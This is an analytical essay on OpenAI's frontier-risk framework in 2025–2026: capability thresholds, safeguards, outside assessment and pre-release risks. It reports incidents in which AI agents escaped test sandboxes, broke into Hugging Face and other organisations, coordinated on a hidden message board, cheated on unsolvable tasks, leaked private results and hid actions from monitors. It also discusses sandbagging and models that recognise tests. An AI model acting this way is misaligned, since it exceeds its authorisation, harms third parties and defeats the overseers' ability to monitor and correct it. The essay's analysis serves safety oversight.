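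Scores can also be too high. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warns that a model with a web browser may look up the answers and score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. On a small test, the score also depends on which questions were chosen. OpenAI's margins of error don't cover this, because OpenAI calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at the same questions, which only captures variation between attempts. So "lower bound" correctly describes what testers miss when they don't try hard enough, but it doesn't guarantee that the true danger is at least as high as the score suggests.

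### The first High model in biology

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run commands and carry out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the classification as a precaution.

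From ChatGPT agent onwards, OpenAI's case for releasing models treated as High in biology depended on the safeguards working. Three months earlier, OpenAI had written that even its most advanced models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or hacking without safeguards, so a failed safeguard would not have mattered much. OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution.

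The biology results that OpenAI published with GPT-5.3-Codex show why the evidence was hard to interpret. Every model in the comparison beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, but fell below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures. Neither test measures whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, which is what the threshold is about.

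*Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, which works on biosecurity, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High before it had proof, for letting outsiders attack the safeguards and for continuing to monitor the product. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), American and British government institutes also worked with the company to test its safeguards against biological misuse.

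The American institute, CAISI, also found two flaws in ChatGPT agent's general security. Its experts first considered OpenAI's other protections one at a time and thought they made the flaws useless to an attacker. The experts then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and in about half of their attempts they could take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using.

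### The first High model in hacking

In November 2025, OpenAI placed the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross the threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI treated it as High.

OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills. It had a test for each.

| Skill | Test | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Main limitation |
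|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | professional-level hacking competitions | about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex | isolated skills and pre-scripted paths |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench, which asks a model to break into web applications with real flaws | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | web applications only |
| Running a whole attack | Cyber Range, a simulated computer network | above the threshold, with some scenarios unsolved | no active defenders, and less clutter than a real network |

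GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three tests. OpenAI considers this necessary for High capability but not sufficient, since a model could pass the tests and still fail against a well-defended company. OpenAI had reason to place earlier models below High because each had failed at least one test. It could not rule out High capability for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it applied the safeguards without concluding that the model had reached High.

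An outside test suggests that the model was classified early. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found it strong on narrow, well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning and at working out how to evade detection. The model completed none of the full scenarios in Irregular's benchmark. An early classification isn't necessarily a mistake, because a precautionary rule is supposed to take effect before the danger is certain.

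It is less clear whether OpenAI should have applied it sooner. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. But on CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the two models differed by only three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the difference was about three attempts and could easily have been chance. OpenAI also weighed other evidence and may have had better reasons for separating the two models. Still, if scores are only lower bounds, narrowly failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. A company that treats scores as lower bounds should set its indicative thresholds well below the score it is worried about.

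By May 2026, OpenAI said that, as part of its general practice, it treats a model as having reached the threshold when it can't rule that out. This practice has made the High label much more common. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both hacking and biology. The label now covers models that might barely qualify as well as models far past the threshold, so it is a weaker indication of how dangerous a particular model is.

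The consequences of a wrong classification also differ between the two thresholds. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, some customers get unnecessary refusals. If it wrongly treats one as Critical, it has to stop training under the 2025 framework. OpenAI therefore has much more reason to look for evidence against a Critical classification than against a High one. In August, it had to decide whether to treat Astra as Critical.

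### What counts as enough protection

OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model. For misuse, this means that every plausible route to the harm that OpenAI knows of must be covered by at least one of three claims:

- *Robustness*: malicious users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- *Usage monitoring*: if the model does help them, automated systems or staff catch them before they do too much harm.
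- *Trust-based access*: the people who can use the model won't use it to cause the harm.

If a model could cause harm by itself, OpenAI might instead argue that the model can't carry out the necessary tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it has no access to the systems it would need.

For each safeguard, OpenAI picks a measure of how well it works and a score it must reach. Testers might record how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, what share of harmful requests the monitors detect, or how quickly staff fix a known weakness. The framework doesn't give the required scores.

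The combined effect of safeguards is also hard to estimate because their failures may overlap. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 90% of the ones the model answers. If the two fail independently, 1% of requests get through. If the trick that gets past the model also gets past the monitor, the figure could be as high as 10%. OpenAI would need to test the safeguards together to know which figure is closer, and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent shows that combinations can surprise even experienced testers.

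OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as ones for help stealing passwords. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors also check for suspicious activity and send the riskiest requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Fortune (2026), also listed investigations of attackers and "trusted access for advanced capabilities".

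#### Vetted users and staged releases

A model usually can't tell a security engineer testing a company's network from a criminal attacking it, because both ask for much the same help. Refusals can't solve this problem. With trusted access, OpenAI can instead check people's identities, rely on existing customer relationships, limit how much each user can do and make it hard for banned users to return. It can then give defenders abilities that it withholds from everyone else, though this gives attackers a reason to steal trusted accounts.

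OpenAI can also release a model to a small group and widen access if nothing goes wrong. This works well for finding common problems, such as a jailbreak that many users discover by accident, but much less well for rare attackers. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 1% chance of including one. The trial would almost certainly pass without a serious attack, whether or not the safeguards could stop one.

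### When a rival is less careful

One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's model is High or Critical and lacks comparable protection. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and share information to show that it is still more protective than the rival.

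A reasonable argument for this clause is that if anyone can get help with an attack from a rival's unprotected model, a refusal from OpenAI may prevent few attacks while still annoying legitimate users.

But the argument works only if attackers can use the other model. The clause also applies when a rival has only *developed* one, which outsiders can't use unless they steal it. OpenAI could still keep its safeguards in that case, since it would be hard to argue that lowering them added no meaningful risk. But it would be making that judgment itself, about a competitor's model that it can't fully inspect. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model.

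If several companies use the same rule, standards could decline as Stelling and colleagues feared, even if every company judges the risk honestly. Each could correctly find that its own change adds little to a risk the others have already raised. An absolute limit on risk would prevent this, because each company would have to count the harm its model might do, no matter how badly its competitors behaved.

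OpenAI can take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI has to announce a change only when it invokes the clause, so competition could influence an ordinary decision without an announcement.

### Tests before release and tests during training

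OpenAI times the procedure to product launches. It tests every covered model before deployment, writes each safeguards report about a particular deployment, and tests during training only when its forecasts indicate a need. This timing suits a release threshold better than a development threshold, because OpenAI has finished most of the training by launch.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies at one point in time, rather than each model just before its release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and described how staff used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically. This would cover models that a company never releases, although a dangerous one could still appear between rounds.

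### Models that recognize a test

All of these tests rely on the model performing as well as it can. OpenAI calls it *sandbagging* when a model performs so differently in a test from how it would in real use that the test is invalid. It responds by either finding a test that overcomes the problem or using a cautious upper estimate of how well the model would have done without sandbagging.

Both depend on noticing the sandbagging first. The "cannot rule out" rule offers little protection here. It makes OpenAI cautious when a model scores well and the meaning of the score is uncertain. A model that deliberately failed would score low, and OpenAI might then believe it had ruled the danger out.

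There is evidence that models have some of the abilities this would take. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex got nearly perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than the humans who took them. These scores don't show that the model would sabotage research unprompted. However, Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites its joint work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently depending on whether they are aware of being evaluated, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring, whatever the model's reasons.

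Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and can compare its results with those of a version trained further on the task. If training on a few examples produces a sudden jump in skill, the model may already have had the skill. These checks take time, which is scarce in the days before a launch.

### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI chooses the tests, sets the passing scores, appoints the committee that interprets them and decides how much risk to accept. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the industry's standard practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued that this can bias the results and makes them hard to compare, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*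 (2024).

OpenAI brings in outside testers mostly at its own discretion. Under the framework, it will arrange outside tests of a model's capabilities if it thinks a deployment warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". OpenAI also sets the terms of their work. METR (2026) had good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It received a version without the usual restrictions and could read the model's unedited reasoning. But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

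#### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's response, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

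The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI said that separate research leaders were responsible for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times, which did not withdraw its story, had likewise reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, subject by subject.

Constantin worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. Specialists may well run better tests in their own fields, and the Safety Advisory Group can still compare their findings. But some dangers span several fields, such as the mix of hacking skill and long unsupervised work that OpenAI warned about in 2025, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing them.

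#### Outside assessors inside the company

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether models do this in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the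 benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

These projects cover training and internal use, which pre-release tests are most likely to miss. The main complaint is about access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

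Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual assessors. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own statements support much of the article's description. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concedes that its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on its requests for more information and can ask it to remove confidential material from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about.

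The agreement does have some protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can pass them to the board, which can overrule the chief executive, so the complete findings may affect OpenAI's decisions more than the public version does.

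Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. He also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration, which could make other employees reluctant to talk to the assessors. All three consider the programme a retreat from the promise.

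None of the four is due to review how the Safety Advisory Group assigns a model's level, either. The closest to such a review is a second Transluce project, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to run for about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

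## Theft, insiders and escaped models: harm that can occur before release

Even if a company withholds a model from the public, somebody can steal its weights and employees can misuse it. The model can also act without authorization while the company trains it, tests it or uses it internally.

Until 2026, people who worried about these dangers argued mostly from hypothetical cases. In July of that year, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, so no release threshold would have applied to it.

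### Stolen weights

A model's weights are worth stealing as soon as training has made the model useful, which may be months before release. Withholding the model reduces the risk of theft a little, because a popular product needs copies of the weights on many servers and each copy is a possible target. But researchers need copies too. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, some of these are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects companies to do this less.

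The usual scale for describing how well a company protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. They grade security by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
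| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | state hacking agencies and similar institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | the most capable of those institutions, when the theft is a top priority |

The RAND team identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the RAND report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn SL5, the top of the scale, into detailed requirements, describes attackers with state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

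A company could use these levels to write a development threshold. With SL3 security, for example, it might train a model that criminals would like to steal, but not one that a major power would prioritize stealing. The required level depends on who would want to steal the model, and therefore on what the model can do, but hardly at all on whether the company plans to sell it.

The same defences will stop fewer attackers as time passes. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay proposing a national effort to reach SL5, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A company that can keep criminals out this year might therefore fail to next year, even if its defences stay the same.

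A thief may not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the theft of research know-how, such as a better training method, and identifies 44 possible attacks. Some of these secrets are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation or read off a screen. A rival could use them to build its own dangerous model even if the original weights remained secure.

### People inside the company

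Employees can misuse a model without stealing it, because they already have access. Many work with versions that don't refuse any requests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* suggests that a malicious insider could use a model to give its own weights to a foreign government, or remove its safety filters and have it organise a huge cyberattack. Withholding release protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but not by employees.

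These examples are hypothetical, but the possibility that a hostile government might recruit an employee makes the benefit of restricting access much smaller than the earlier calculation suggested. That calculation used invented figures and gave 0.00015 expected attacks for a model restricted to 300 employees, against 0.1 for a public release. It assumed that employees were no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that a hostile government has recruited an employee to attempt one, and that half of such attempts succeed. The company should then expect 0.005 successful attacks, more than 30 times as many as before. This is still only a twentieth of the figure for public release, so restricting access remains worthwhile.

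Companies protect against insiders by limiting who can use a model, recording what users do with it and restricting what data can leave the network. OpenAI says it uses such controls and has a dedicated insider-risk programme. Versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests need the tightest limits.

The people with access may not all be employees. In April 2026, within days of the limited release of Mythos, Anthropic began investigating a report that an unauthorized group had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). The report concerned use of the model, not theft of its weights. If it was right, restricting the model to approved users depended on the contractor's security.

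### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model has to find a flaw in a piece of software and write code that exploits it. OpenAI ran the models in sandboxes without direct internet access. It also turned off the filters that stop customers from using its products for serious hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

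OpenAI published a technical report on what followed. Two models were involved, both working as *agents*, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps. The main one was an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with copies of itself. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which OpenAI also sells, running with reduced safeguards.

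Agents that couldn't solve their tasks began looking for answers elsewhere. They got onto the internet on 8 July, guessed that Hugging Face might have the solutions, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and staff messaging system. Agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

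OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but without being told to, they set up a message board inside shared software and used it to exchange passwords, techniques and requests for help.

#### Why the agents did it

The test itself explains much of this behavior. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for similar cheating.

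The agents gained nothing by it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the correct answer. They had read the public version of the grading software and believed they also had to prove they had used the intended method, but OpenAI's own version didn't check the method.

Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another saw that an attack on Hugging Face went beyond its instructions and paused, then continued when a different agent posted "GO". The refusals are encouraging evidence about the models, but they did little to protect Hugging Face, because the willing agents could continue the attack without the others.

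#### How people noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's security software raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days by then. On 20 July investigators connected the activity to the break-in, and OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

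OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were communicating through the shared software, but the people on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of that software. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. Better sandboxes would have helped, as would a person who knew about all three events and had the authority to stop the tests.

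#### The version inside was the more dangerous one

OpenAI later measured how often its models attack computer systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's products. So customers were using a safer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than the one in OpenAI's test.

Any framework based on capability thresholds requires a company to test a model with its refusals and filters off, which creates some of the danger the test is meant to reveal.

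However, OpenAI could have monitored these tests. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. A monitor that only alerts people needn't lower a model's score. By October, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. When it replayed the July activity through the new system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a good result, but a known attack is an easier test than a new one because the designers know what the monitor has to catch.

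### What Anthropic found when it looked

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic halted its own hacking tests and searched its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). All three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, which runs some of Anthropic's evaluations.

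These were a different kind of failure. Claude didn't have to break out, because somebody had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they generally treated real systems as part of the exercise. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* gives the details:

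- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that had the same domain name as the fictional target. Anthropic considered this the most serious case.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library used by programmers. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded it.
- An internal research model reached a live system but stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

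Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that a company can't rely on a model's good intentions alone to contain it. A model that would refuse to attack a real person may still attack one if its developers have wrongly told it that the target is fictional.

The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of halting its tests on 23 July, which suggests that the evidence was easy enough to find once somebody looked.

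Doan also mentions breaches by models from Google DeepMind and Meta in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. OpenAI reported in August that, during an external test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and tried to get around limits on an outside service. The agents had internet access in that test but had not been told explicitly how they could use it.

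### Unauthorized acts during everyday work

A model can also break its restrictions while staff are using it for practical work. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model became known for disproving a famous conjecture in geometry. Transformer reported that, during internal use, the model ignored an instruction to keep some benchmark results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI took the model out of service until it had built new safeguards.

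Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for withdrawing the model and publishing a candid account. But in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he rejects the idea that a company can keep using a model that regularly tries to evade its restrictions as long as monitors catch each attempt. He accepts monitoring as an extra layer of protection, but not as a medium- or long-term solution, because the model's successors will be better at evading the monitors. His objection is strongest if the company fixes each incident separately without finding out why the model behaves this way.

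Sabotage of research by a model would be harder to notice than a break-in. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A model in that position could alter a few numbers or bury an inconvenient result, and there would be no outside victim to report it. Transformer presents this as a possibility, not as something that has happened. It is still the clearest case of how a model could do lasting harm without leaving the company, because it could make its successors less safe than their developers believe.

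### The September incident

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after July and paused some reinforcement learning in August. On 20 September another model in training reached the internet.

An OpenAI agent was asked to identify a person from clues about a blog post, using only an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the first answer it received was "The capital of France is Paris". The agent sent 18 more questions, most of them containing clues from the task, but never identified the person.

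The outcome was harmless, but the failure mattered because OpenAI had written a safety case for the training run. The safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held. The system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. However, the run failed to stop automatically, staff were confused about whether it should have, and about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

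OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, for 11 days. It also abandoned the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences during the pause. With some code and hints from researchers, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October. It had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors.

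Von Arx, of the AI safety group Nightingale, had asked Doan whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this". The attacks during the pause suggest that OpenAI looked well beyond the original gap. They also show that many other gaps remained two months after the company had begun strengthening its defences. OpenAI judged the repaired protections sufficient but acknowledged that future models might find new weaknesses, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The research systems are still physically connected to the outside world because they need some connections to operate.

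### Three stages, with a review between them

By November 2026, OpenAI had stopped treating release as the main point at which a model becomes risky. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The main protections change from stage to stage.

| Stage | What happens | Protections that matter most |
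|---|---|---|
| Research | OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model in sandboxes | isolation from the internet and other systems, with close monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model for practical work | increasingly, the model's alignment and controls on what it can do, with monitoring whenever it uses tools |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use the model | alignment and controls on what it can do, with monitoring in most settings |

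During training, OpenAI can't yet be confident about how the model will behave, so it relies on keeping the model isolated. An assistant that helps with real work can't stay isolated because it needs access to code, files and other services. OpenAI then has to depend more on the model's tendency to stay within its instructions, and on controls such as having a second model review risky actions before they take effect.

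This fills much of the gap that the 2023 framework left around internal use. But OpenAI has said only that the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move between stages, not that it must approve each one. OpenAI's more detailed guidelines from September cover reinforcement learning but leave out both kinds of deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

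#### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, the company OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was better than earlier ones at persisting when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds.

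OpenAI held back the new version because of how it behaved. Its hacking ability alone doesn't explain the decision, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month. Capability thresholds like High and Critical don't measure behavior, and two models at the same level can differ a lot in how reliably they follow instructions.

Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the year's incidents came from internal evaluations, and that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

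A lower bar for internal use is hard to justify for these faults. A model that exceeds its authorization and misreports its work is at least as worrying when it can reach the company's training code as when it is organising a customer's files. But OpenAI can monitor its staff's use more closely than its customers', and employees may know which faults to look for. The lower bar would be reasonable if those advantages outweighed the risk from the model's greater access, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison.

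### How well contained is an unreleased model?

The incidents show that a model is not always contained before its developer releases it, but they are consistent with the argument that fewer people can misuse an unreleased model.

The difference arises partly because the risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have access, while the risk that a model will act without authorization grows with the number of times it runs. A model may run hundreds of thousands of times before release. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs found about one incident for every 47,000. A sandbox that contained the model in 99.99% of those runs would still have failed about 14 times.

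OpenAI describes the July incident as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, long persistence and bad influence from other agents. The full attack on Hugging Face probably did need all of these, but the first step needed much less. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break out because its task depended on online files that it couldn't open. The September model was trying to identify a blogger. Neither was taking a hacking test, so a company can't solve the problem by adding precautions only to those tests.

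There may also be more cases than are known, since companies have found many of the known ones only by searching old records. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of the activity was more odd than destructive. For example, agents posted messages on a German wiki, including advice on getting around sandboxes. When the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

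If sandboxes will sometimes fail, monitors need to catch escapes quickly. The September incident is good evidence that they can. But METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October.

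OpenAI now regularly has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes. A company could use a similar test as a development threshold and stop training when a model can get out without the monitors noticing. This would be a more direct threshold than any score on a hacking test. The company would have to repeat the test during training, because a later version of the model may escape even if an earlier one failed. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend something close to this, in which unfinished versions of a model attack the systems that hold it. Before running the test, the company would need to be confident that the sandbox can hold the model.

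## The first model above the development threshold: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

In early August 2026, while OpenAI was still repairing its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, it tested an upcoming model called Astra, which had played no part in the incident. OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, and it released the model less than four weeks later. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

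In between, OpenAI stopped some training and continued the rest under stricter controls. It described many new safeguards but did not publish a separate Critical standard. By early December, it had apparently not yet published a rewritten framework.

### From August 7 to September 3

After a few days of tests, OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of August 6, that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced it the next day. It introduced isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent. It paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

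OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". So at least part of the slowdown began before OpenAI announced anything about Astra.

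On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

It is hard to tell how much of this pause was due to the Critical threshold. In August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but in September it wrote that it had paused the training after that incident to strengthen its infrastructure. OpenAI would probably have stopped some of this training even if Astra had been mediocre at hacking.

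OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The larger runs it had been holding back were for future versions of Astra, so it was resuming work on successors to a model it had not yet cleared for release.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that most customers would not get the model's strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI gave those first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

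### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's evidence was mostly about one of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is to develop exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% even at the lowest level of effort tested. OpenAI thought this score might overstate Astra's ability, because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered.

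OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. During the test, it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

Other tests gave similar results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
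| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own sandboxes | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
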